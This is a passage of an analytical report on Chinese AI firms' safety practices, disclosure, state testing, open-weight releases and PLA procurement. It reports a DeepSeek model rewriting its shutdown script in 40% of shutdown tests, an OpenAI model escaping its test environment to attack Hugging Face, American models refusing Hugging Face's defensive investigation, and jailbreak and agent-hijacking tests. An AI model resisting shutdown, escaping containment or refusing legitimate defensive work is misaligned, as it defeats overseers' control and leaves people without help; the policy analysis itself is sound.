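The 0.01 gap between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful with seven reviewers. The letter grades also slightly understate the scores, because the institute seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66, for example, is just below the 2.7 that a B- is worth. If Zhipu's letter grades were exact, its overall score would be 0.57 instead of 0.88, so its three Fs must include some partial credit.

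The three Chinese firms did least badly on current harms, a domain that relies heavily on benchmarks of behavior such as refusing harmful requests. All three failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside review of those tests, and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable systems. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the registration tests.

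The reviewers also linked the ratings to regulation, writing of each Chinese firm that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". They described relying entirely on government guidance for the safety of highly advanced AI as "complete passivity". Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), viewed the influence of regulation more favourably, commending the Chinese firms for practices that domestic rules require. The institute judged that rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave those firms a stronger baseline than Western companies on some indicators.

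Both views can be right. If regulation is the main reason a firm is careful, the firm will probably be least careful where regulation doesn't apply, as with a model it uses only internally, which could include a stolen one. Zhipu may be a partial exception, because the reviewers credited it with building some safety research into its products and with some measures against threats from models it uses internally.

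Two Western firms, Elon Musk's xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33), scored below Zhipu and Alibaba. But since the previous edition, Zhipu had fallen from a D to a D- and DeepSeek from a D to an F, while Alibaba had stayed at a D-.

The index is also imperfect evidence of how careful a company is. The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, and admits that it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Zhipu answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Not answering could lower their scores in two ways, because they lose any credit their answers would have earned and because taking part is itself one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures its opinions more than its conduct.

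The largest gap for this comparison is information on how firms protect their model weights. Companies rarely disclose this, so the institute could not assess it, and a firm that received an F might still guard stolen weights very well.

### How often the firms publish safety results

The index judges each company as a whole, while SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed individual models. It covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. Reuters reported the findings on 9 October, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes them.

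SemiAnalysis found 31 releases (3.6%) with a published safety result that it could match to a specific model. Only nine of these (1.1% of all releases) had the result available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. That leaves 13 with some safety disclosure but no result that it could match to the model.

People who cite the count tend to confuse the first two figures. For example, the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives 3.6% as the share of releases "accompanied by" a safety report, but 22 of the 31 results appeared only after launch. A late result is much less useful for an open-weight model, because anyone may have downloaded the weights by then.

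The 3.6% figure probably makes the firms look somewhat worse than they are. The 857 releases from nine companies must include many minor versions, and a small model that runs on a phone needs less testing than a flagship. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when these firms' models were much less dangerous. Counting only each firm's most capable models since 2025 would measure current practice more fairly.

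SemiAnalysis acknowledges that the firms may also have run tests they did not publish, and they have certainly run some to register their chatbots. Government bodies also test models. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek and rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT did not name the model in most of the results it has reported, so customers cannot use those results to choose a safer one.

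Unpublished registration tests may partly explain why 813 releases came without published safety results on offensive content, but they don't explain the lack of results on weapons or loss of control. The companies readily publish other test scores, at least for mathematics and coding. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it published a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, risks and tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention in the card of any safety evaluation before release, though it acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results. CAISI noted that Zhipu likewise reported nothing on how easily an attacker could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked on a task.

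A company that has already written a long report about its model could add a good safety result with little extra work. If the report includes no such result, the company most likely did not run the test or did not like the outcome.

### The disclosures of autumn 2026

Within two months of the SemiAnalysis count, two of the nine firms had published much more than usual.

Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026 and later published an 81-page system card for it. The card included independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks, and Thorbecke reports that no major Chinese AI company had done this before. In its launch announcement, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and the system card "in the coming days", so customers could read about Hy4's capabilities before they could read about its risks. If Tencent held back the weights until the card was ready, the delay did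 little harm, because the company could still have corrected a serious problem on its own servers.

The announcement's section on safeguards emphasizes cybersecurity and biological safety, which suggests that Tencent takes these dangers most seriously. Elsewhere, Tencent advertises that Hy4 is advancing to the next stage of "Recursive Self-Improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI. It gives the example of Hy4 improving the systems that Tencent uses to train smaller models. Many safety researchers consider recursive self-improvement one of the likelier ways to lose control of AI, but the announcement presents it only as a selling point.

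DeepSeek's disclosure came three weeks later. It had paid Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, to test its V4 Pro model for five dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms, but DeepSeek chose its own examiner, and Concordia AI could only put questions to the model, without inspecting how it works. DeepSeek still did well by industry standards, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had complained that even the leading American companies get almost no truly independent review.

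The results were unflattering, which is some evidence that the independence was real. V4 Pro was much safer than its predecessor, and its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It showed only limited ability to copy or improve itself. In shutdown tests, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases. Additional guardrails outside the model reduced this to 12%.

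Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown results because the model often showed signs of detecting the test. A model that detects a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or it might treat the test as a game and resist shutdown more. The 40% figure could therefore be too low or too high.

The guardrails also made a large difference in other tests. When attackers adapted their methods to get past the model's defences, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored between 18 and 47 of those points. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports both the gains and that attackers can bypass the safeguards. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights without adding guardrails gets the lower safety scores.

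This assessment also came late. If the "0813" in the model's name stands for 13 August, the report appeared 15 weeks after the version it describes. By then DeepSeek had a newer model, V4.1 Flash, which the assessment does not cover.

### A change of practice or a few cases

Thorbecke argues that Chinese practice is now changing, and points to Tencent, DeepSeek and three other companies. Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship while keeping a more powerful version closed. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, also lists a new safety department at ByteDance among the news of October 2026. These six companies, which do not include Baidu, are among the nine that SemiAnalysis studied.

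A rough calculation suggests that the rate of disclosure may not have improved. The nine firms released 857 models in about 68 months, or between 12 and 13 a month. At that pace, they would have released about 30 more between mid-September and the start of December. The DeepSeek model appears to date from August, so it belongs in the earlier count, as another case where results came after launch. If Hy4 were the only well-documented model since then, the rate would be about 3%, slightly lower than before. Other firms may have published results that would raise this figure, but it would take several to make a clear difference.

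Flagship models matter more than the average release, though, which favours Thorbecke's view. Five firms took some extra precaution with a leading model within a few months, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They also had a common reason to do so. Xi spoke about loss of control in July, the new governance framework followed in September, and officials have since announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI. A company that expects mandatory tests can gain by practising early, and perhaps by influencing what the tests contain.

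However, disclosure has changed less than behaviour. Only Tencent and DeepSeek stand out for publishing outside tests of extreme risks. Each has had time to do so only once, and neither is obliged to continue. The American firms' retreat from their pause pledges shows how quickly a voluntary practice can weaken when competitors don't follow it. Each company's next flagship model will provide better evidence of its disclosure practice than anything published so far, especially if the company publishes bad results before launch.

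Little of this openness would extend to a stolen model. A firm could not publish a system card for a model whose origin it was hiding, and it could not hire Concordia AI to test the model without revealing or lying about that origin. The firm would still have its expertise, and the people who prepared Hy4's 81 pages could run many of the same tests privately on stolen weights if their managers wanted the results.

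## Safety research, testing and release decisions at the firms

Alibaba and Zhipu publish few safety results, but both employ people to make their models safer, and some of that work is public. Most of it concerns what a model says to users, and outside testers have measured how well it works. In the second half of 2026, several firms had to decide what to do with a model that was good at hacking. Those decisions are better evidence of care than a company's statements about itself.

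### What the firms' researchers have built

Alibaba's Qwen team released the best-documented tool, a family of guard models called Qwen3Guard, with a technical report in 2025. A guard model is a separate, usually smaller model that checks users' questions and a chatbot's answers and flags the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, and even its largest version can run on a single graphics processor.

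Most earlier guard models sorted text into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a middle label, "controversial", for material whose harm depends on the setting, and the operator decides how to treat it. For example, a homework app could block a frank discussion of drug doses that a hospital would allow. One version of Qwen3Guard classifies finished text, and another classifies an answer piece by piece as the chatbot generates it, so the operator can cut off a dangerous answer before the user has read all of it.

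Its list of harms includes instructions for making weapons, hacking and committing other crimes, as well as self-harm, leaked personal data and "politically sensitive topics". A company preparing for registration would find much of that useful. The list doesn't include loss of control. A text filter would be poorly suited to catching that anyway, because the danger lies in what an agent does with the tools it can use.

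Anyone can download Qwen3Guard and use it to filter another model's prompts and responses. A military institute or state security bureau that received stolen weights could do this with modest effort, so it couldn't plausibly blame a lack of expertise if it ran the stolen model without filters.

Zhipu's closest equivalent from the same year is a short safety evaluation in its technical report on GLM-4.5. Zhipu used SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions that researchers at Tsinghua and elsewhere had published in 2023. The questions cover seven subjects, such as mental health, privacy and illegal activities. GLM-4.5 got about 90% of them right and did worst on unfairness and bias. A multiple-choice exam shows whether a model can recognize the safe answer, but a model that does very well on it could still write malware on request.

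Baidu's public record on safety is much thinner. Its 2025 technical report on the Ernie 4.5 models mostly covers their architecture and efficient training, and Baidu has no well-known counterpart to Qwen3Guard. It used to keep its models closed but has since released the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Outsiders could therefore test those models as CAISI tested GLM-5.2. *Red Lines*, from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, is one outside assessment that includes Baidu. It recommends that the US Department of Energy set up a classified programme to attack Chinese models in search of weaknesses. If the results were also classified, the public would learn nothing more about Baidu from them.

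Outsiders can see little of the firms' internal reviews before a release. China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules in April 2026 that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The committees are supposed to review projects in advance. Because this duty applies to projects rather than public services, it might cover some models that registration doesn't. But a company's committee works for the company, and it reviews a plan before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do.

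### Tests by state-backed institutes

State-funded or state-run institutes do much of the Chinese work on extreme risks. They often test the firms' models, so their work is easily mistaken for the firms' own.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI. The two also published test results that, according to AI Frontiers, build on the best practice worldwide. In the framework, a "red line" marks an unacceptable outcome, and a "yellow line" gives early warning that a model has some of the abilities needed to cause it. The laboratory's tests cover seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and AI that does AI research without human control. In the first round (July 2025), no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology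 and chemistry.

Later that year the laboratory and two partners built PACEbench, a hacking benchmark designed to be more realistic than earlier tests, which had mostly consisted of isolated puzzles. It required models to navigate networks of several computers with real defences. AI Safety in China reports that none of seven leading models got past defences such as web application firewalls. Models have become much better at hacking since, so the result is now mainly useful as a baseline.

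The laboratory trains large models itself, so it understands them better than a tester who can only send questions over the internet, according to Paul Triolo of the Asia Society in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports from the July 2026 World AI Conference. Training models also makes it a competitor of the firms it might examine. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has any legal power to demand early access to models from Alibaba, Zhipu or Baidu, or that a bad result would automatically affect a model's approval. The laboratory may have more influence through standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the AI safety working group that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, set up in March 2026, according to AI Safety in China.

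CAICT, the government think tank behind the Industry Alliance's safety commitments, published harsher findings from its 2025 tests of 15 open-weight coding models, which covered both faulty code and malicious use. AI Safety in China reports that testers posing as non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

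CAICT published most of these results without names. According to ChinAI, nine of the 15 models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Only four of the 15 were rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk. Zhipu's four models could be the four with better ratings, so it's possible that none of them were rated medium or high risk.

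Anonymity probably helps CAICT recruit companies, which register to take part and can earn a certificate. Fewer would volunteer if a poor result appeared under their name. But anonymity also means that a firm with a high-risk model feels little public pressure to fix it.

CAICT has also been slow to test for loss of control. In November 2025 it ranked that risk as a "medium-low" priority because it judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely soon. The new version of its safety benchmark, released in February 2026, includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark, and AI Safety in China could not say when the rest would follow.

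A state body that had stolen a model could ask the Shanghai laboratory to test it in secret, whether a company, the army or the ministry was going to run it.

### What American testers found in GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 are the most detailed independent measurements of a Chinese firm's work. CAISI first measured the model's capabilities, because weak safeguards matter more on a more capable model.

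| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits for known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability as level with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. If Zhipu had received stolen weights for Mythos Preview that summer, it would have had to handle a model far more dangerous at hacking than any it had built, using routines it had developed for weaker models.

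CAISI tested the safeguards by giving each model 30 openly malicious requests. It then repeated the requests using the most effective of 30 publicly known "jailbreaks" for each model, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times. Jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past the refusal often gained little.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks, which contain no such warning signs. In each task, the model receives vulnerable software and has up to 300 steps to turn the flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 apparently learned to recognize malicious wording better than dangerous work. This weakness is understandable, because people who defend software also build exploits, and a model that refused all such tasks would be of little use to them.

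GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI graded how fully a model complied, not whether its answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer about a pathogen would count against GLM-5.2 as much as a correct one.

In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' server-side filters switched on, as ordinary customers use them, while GLM-5.2 ran from downloaded weights, without any filters that Zhipu may use on its own service. Some of the gap could therefore come from the missing filters rather than poorer training, and CAISI warns that tests through Zhipu's service might have produced different results. For anyone who downloads the weights, the model without filters is the right thing to test. A stolen copy of an American model would also run without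 its developer's server-side filters, so it would probably refuse less than these results suggest.

GLM-5.2 did best on what CAISI calls agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions planted in something it reads, such as an email telling it to forward private files to a stranger. CAISI built a simulated office with email, calendars and documents and tried 31 publicly known attacks. None worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software generated new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

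This fits a firm that works hardest on the dangers its customers would notice. A business that gives an agent access to its email has more reason to care whether strangers can take over the agent than whether the same model would help someone attack another company. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 for loss of control.

### Safeguards improve while control does not

Concordia AI has tracked frontier AI risk for longer than most organizations. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares the risks from Chinese and Western models in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model gets a Risk Index, which rises as the model becomes more capable and falls as its safeguards improve.

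The platform's first results came out in late 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The risk indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those of Alibaba's Qwen models peaked early and then declined. That decline is some evidence that Alibaba noticed a problem and worked on it, although the platform only measures models and can't show what the company intended.

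In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Incentives probably explain part of the difference. Refusing certain requests helps a model pass China's registration tests and helps firms in any country avoid bad publicity. At the time, no customer or regulator made the sale of a model conditional on tests of whether it would let its operators shut it down. Concordia's monitor also covers American models, so the stagnation isn't limited to Chinese firms.

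The August update was more alarming, with Concordia AI finding that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. But Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform less than four weeks earlier, and a new method can change an index as much as new models can. Comparing the severalfold rise with the 17 to 50% in the first report is therefore weak evidence of a sudden jump in risk. Zhipu soon showed that hacking risk, at least, had increased.

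### Three firms with a model that could hack

In August 2026 Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights from the public for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time Zhipu would test the model and strengthen its controls, and only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

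Zhipu had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to do cyber tasks by having it practise them. In Zhipu's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 had been far behind in June, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models Zhipu tested.

Zhipu deserves some credit for doing three things it had not done for GLM-5.2: it measured a dangerous capability before publishing the weights, told the public about it and accepted a delay while competitors were releasing models every few weeks.

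Zhipu's two-week safety delay was still short, only four days longer than the wait Moonshot had planned for Kimi K3. Scientific American reported that Moonshot intended to publish the model's weights ten days after unveiling it on 17 July. New refusals also cannot do much for a model whose users will soon be able to remove them.

The delay makes more sense as time to fix other people's software. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. GLM-5.3 can't help criminals exploit flaws that are fixed before its weights are released. But security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Even if Zhipu had reported many of the flaws earlier, a 14-day delay would leave many systems unpatched.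 Thorbecke reports that Zhipu went on to release the weights in stages.

Moonshot instead reduced the cyber capability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a model with public weights, this is a stronger protection than training the model to refuse, because someone who removes the refusals can use any skill the model still has. A well-equipped group could retrain the model to hack, but that takes data, chips and expertise that most criminals lack.

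The choice also made Moonshot's model less useful, because hacking skill overlaps with programming skill and defenders lose a tool as well. It's hard to say how much less useful without scores from before and after. Moonshot made the change about two months after Zhipu had advertised the same capability, and was not legally required to. Of the three decisions, this one seems most likely to have come from concern for safety itself, unless officials asked for it privately.

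Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed, so it is the only one of the three firms that still has full control of its strongest model. It can correct faults, suspend a dangerous user or withdraw the model.

Alibaba's more closed approach to certain models may have had little to do with safety. Heads of other Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in July that it was a business decision, not a technical or political one. Alibaba runs a large cloud service, so it has a commercial reason to make customers come to it for its best model. The laboratory heads spoke before the latest flagship was released, and safety may have weighed more by then. If the reason was commercial, Alibaba could reverse the policy as soon as a rival's free model began to take its customers.

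### Custody and the case for open weights

A developer can't recall published weights, because copies spread to thousands of machines within days, and releasing a later version with better safeguards leaves the old copies unchanged. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that neither existing regulations nor existing safeguards can contain the resulting risks. It proposes a series of tiers, in which a developer opens a model further only when there is credible evidence that it can keep the risks down.

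Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued in an internal memo in July 2026 that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers also argue that security teams can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and use it for defence. Zhipu made this point when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that an open world "must also have an open shield".

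The defenders' case has at least one good example. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. When Hugging Face investigated the breach, the American models it tried refused to help because their guardrails treated its questions as hacking, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A company under attack can't wait for an American developer to approve its account, and it may not want to send details of its weaknesses to anyone else's servers.

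The counterargument is that attackers can download the same model and have an easier job. A defender has to find and fix every serious flaw and then persuade users to install the fix, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has missed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) weighs the benefits of openness against the loss of control over modified models. The balance depends on the model. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best American models, so publishing it gave attackers less than publishing a leading model would have.

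Much of the dispute is about whether defenders need public weights. Zhipu's two-week programme suggests that many don't. During those weeks its partners could use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws while criminals could not, and Zhipu offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers without handing over the model. A longer programme of the same kind would have kept most of the benefit. But it would have served some defenders badly, such as Hugging Face, which had an emergency, or a small foreign company, which might never qualify as a partner.

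The Chinese government has so far accepted the firms' open releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes that Beijing did not regard the open release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 as an unacceptable risk. Officials also had benefits to consider, since open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. China had new export controls on AI by late October, but Concordia AI judged that they did not mean the end of open-weight releases.

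Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, think open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They point out that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of open models or track their spread, and propose a permanent centre to do both, according to AI Safety in China. GLM-5.3, released a few months later, looks very much like the kind of jump they had in mind.

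A firm that obtained a stolen American model would have a strong reason not to publish its weights, because the original developer could download and recognize them. But the firm could use the stolen model to generate training data for its own next model. If it kept to its habit of openness and published that one, the PLA or a criminal gang could download a model with some of the stolen capability, without the theft ever being discovered.

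### Safety as a duty to comply

Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to people from Chinese AI laboratories around the July 2026 conference, concluded that the laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers followed the government's rules and already found them burdensome. They gave loss of control little priority, although some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

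Graylin's co-author Triolo was impressed at the same conference by how far Chinese thinking on safety had moved. The two accounts are compatible because Triolo was mostly describing institutes and Graylin was describing companies. Graylin's evidence comes from private conversations that nobody else can check, and it predates the GLM-5.3 delay and the Kimi decision. But it agrees well with outside measurements. The firms are fairly good at refusals, which the rules require, but weak in areas the rules don't cover.

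Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, has said that Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular red-teaming. According to ChinAI's summary of an interview, it relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on their reporting problems to the government promptly. If Graylin is right that the companies are waiting for regulators to tell them what to do, this arrangement leaves a gap, because the regulators are relying on the conscience of those companies' researchers.

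Several of the people Graylin met blamed the United States for part of the problem. American export controls limit the chips Chinese firms can buy, and a company short of computing power will use it for training and customers before safety tests. They argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips. The shortage is real. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it ran out of capacity, as Scientific American reported.

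A shortage of computing power is, however, a weak excuse for missing tests. CAISI's test of malicious cyber requests used 30 questions. Repeating each of them with all 30 jailbreaks would still require fewer than a thousand answers, a trivial number for a company that serves the public all day. Long tests of AI agents need far more computing power, but Zhipu found enough to run ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and on rival models when a good score would help sell the product. People who want export controls lifted also have an obvious reason to make this argument to American visitors.

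The argument that shortages hold back safety testing is more convincing for engineers than for chips. Graylin and colleagues report that engineers at Chinese firms spend a lot of time adapting models to domestic hardware. The same engineers would be needed to design good tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, which nobody can simply download and run. The shortage would be acute at a firm that had just received a stolen frontier model, because its best engineers would be busy getting an unfamiliar model to run on the chips they had. Managers would be impatient to use the model, and no regulator would know that the firm had it and that it needed testing.

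## How the PLA buys and deploys AI

The People's Liberation Army relies on companies for its best language models. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, not the government. How carefully the army handles AI therefore depends a good deal on what its units ask suppliers for and whether anyone tests the products before soldiers use them. Some of these requests are public, but any testing takes place out of public view.

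### From notice to delivery

A PLA unit that wants outside help publishes a request for proposal, which describes the product and invites bids. Probasco and colleagues use the term for several kinds of document, including early notices that a unit intends to buy something, requests for price quotations, and open tenders. The unit ranks the bids and sometimes publishes the ranking, and the winner builds and delivers the product. Outsiders can rarely follow a project beyond the ranking.

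In August 2025, a PLA unit requested a system built on a DeepSeek model that could translate several languages, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. The unit probably watches foreign aircraft, and someone there apparently already thought well enough of DeepSeek to name it. The request is not evidence that the system worked, or even that anyone built it.

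The PLA advertises openly because it needs new suppliers. China's state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled with AI, and a secret request would never reach most software companies. Most of the top contract winners are still state-owned, but close to three-quarters of the 338 organizations that CSET analysed reported no state ownership. Those organizations won 764 contracts. Many requests bar companies that have operated for less than three years, although an established contractor can still install a brand-new model.

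### What the army asked for in 2023 and 2024

Probasco and colleagues' collection of more than 9,000 requests covers more of this market than any other. The total overstates the number of AI systems because the researchers counted anything that supports AI, including data storage and virtual reality. They used an OpenAI model to help select the documents and to translate them, then read a large subset themselves, going back to the original Chinese.

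Most of the budgets were small, and contractors often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system.

Many units wanted software to help commanders make decisions. One asked for a system to predict how certain types of events would develop, and another for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The PLA sees weaknesses in its officers' judgement and hopes that software can make up for them. This makes human oversight a weaker safeguard, since a commander who installs a system because he doubts his officers is unlikely to encourage them to overrule it.

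Other units wanted better sensing, especially at sea, where the PLA worries about American submarines. They asked for algorithms that pick out a vessel from sonar noise or combine images from satellites, drones and ships. Requests for surveillance ranged from gate cameras to software that checks phones, possibly soldiers' own, for signs of gambling. Much of the cyber demand was for routine network maintenance, but one unit wanted a platform that would lure intruders into a trap and trace their origin. The PLA also asked for tools to make and detect deepfakes.

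Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task, because many were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks. The study therefore cannot show whether the PLA wants targeting software more than translation software. The researchers also had no information on how well any product performed in tests or whether a unit adopted it.

The collection also contains no classified documents, so it would not show how the PLA handles a stolen model. No unit would advertise for help with one. It would do the work itself or hire a contractor cleared for secret projects. The public requests show how the PLA behaves with models that anyone can buy or download, and its handling of a stolen one might be stricter, if only about secrecy.

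### Whose language models the army uses

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the first PLA or defence-industry procurement document to mention the company appeared in February. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 mentions, some of them in the same documents. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) reported dozens of separate documents over six months that explicitly called for DeepSeek-based tools. The same month, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters review that found a dozen tenders mentioning DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen.

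The counts differ because the researchers searched different records and counted different things, but DeepSeek is well ahead of its Chinese rivals in all of them. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so a few dozen in that time is only a tiny share.

The choice of models has since widened. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report that draws on PLA purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes those records. An October 2024 notice called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 a military buyer wanted servers on which the developers of a command system could use Qwen as well as DeepSeek. In May the military invited comments on a project that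 named Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, all to run on an internal network without internet access.

Military researchers have drawn on American models as well. Haver found PLA patent applications that refer to models from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A mention in a patent doesn't prove use, but some applications describe specific uses. The Academy of Military Sciences' War Research Institute, for example, described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tune a model that turns news into data on political and economic events. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters later reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. So some of these researchers already know how to use an American model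 without its developer's help.

In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick described a forthcoming CSET study of the PLA's language-model purchases, which may give a fuller account. CSET's *Reports* page did not list the study that September.

When a unit runs one of these models on its own network, known as private deployment, the model keeps its trained refusals but has no filters or oversight from the developer. Any other safeguards have to come from the army or its contractor.

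In some projects, a model's refusals would be a defect. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, an environment for practising attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. The required abilities included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which are sensible to try on a range because mistakes there shouldn't reach a real network. A model that refused to attack would not meet the contract's requirements, but the contractor could remove its safeguards cheaply. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of doing so for Zhipu's newest open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

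### Tianji and the claims of its maker

DataExa, a software company in Xiamen, launched its Tianji model in 2023 and calls it China's first military large model. DataExa says it developed Tianji on a platform that includes Zhipu and Tsinghua University's ChatGLM, Meta's Llama and the open model BLOOM. It also says that Tianji serves more than 70 military uses and can cross-check whether intelligence is authentic. Haver treats these statements as a seller's claims. In 2024 DataExa also applied to patent a way of training a Qwen-based military model to invent fewer facts. The company evidently regards invented facts as a problem, but the application doesn't prove that the method works.

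*An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* (China: Technosphere) gives more detail, most of it also from DataExa. Tianji comes in several sizes, and the 130-billion-parameter version apparently needs only six Huawei chips, so a single headquarters could run it. Reportedly, one PLA theatre command uses the model to organize ammunition transport, and a defence academy uses it to plan strikes on targets that may soon move. A joint operations centre reportedly cut the total time for assessing a threat, allocating targets and judging the damage to eight seconds.

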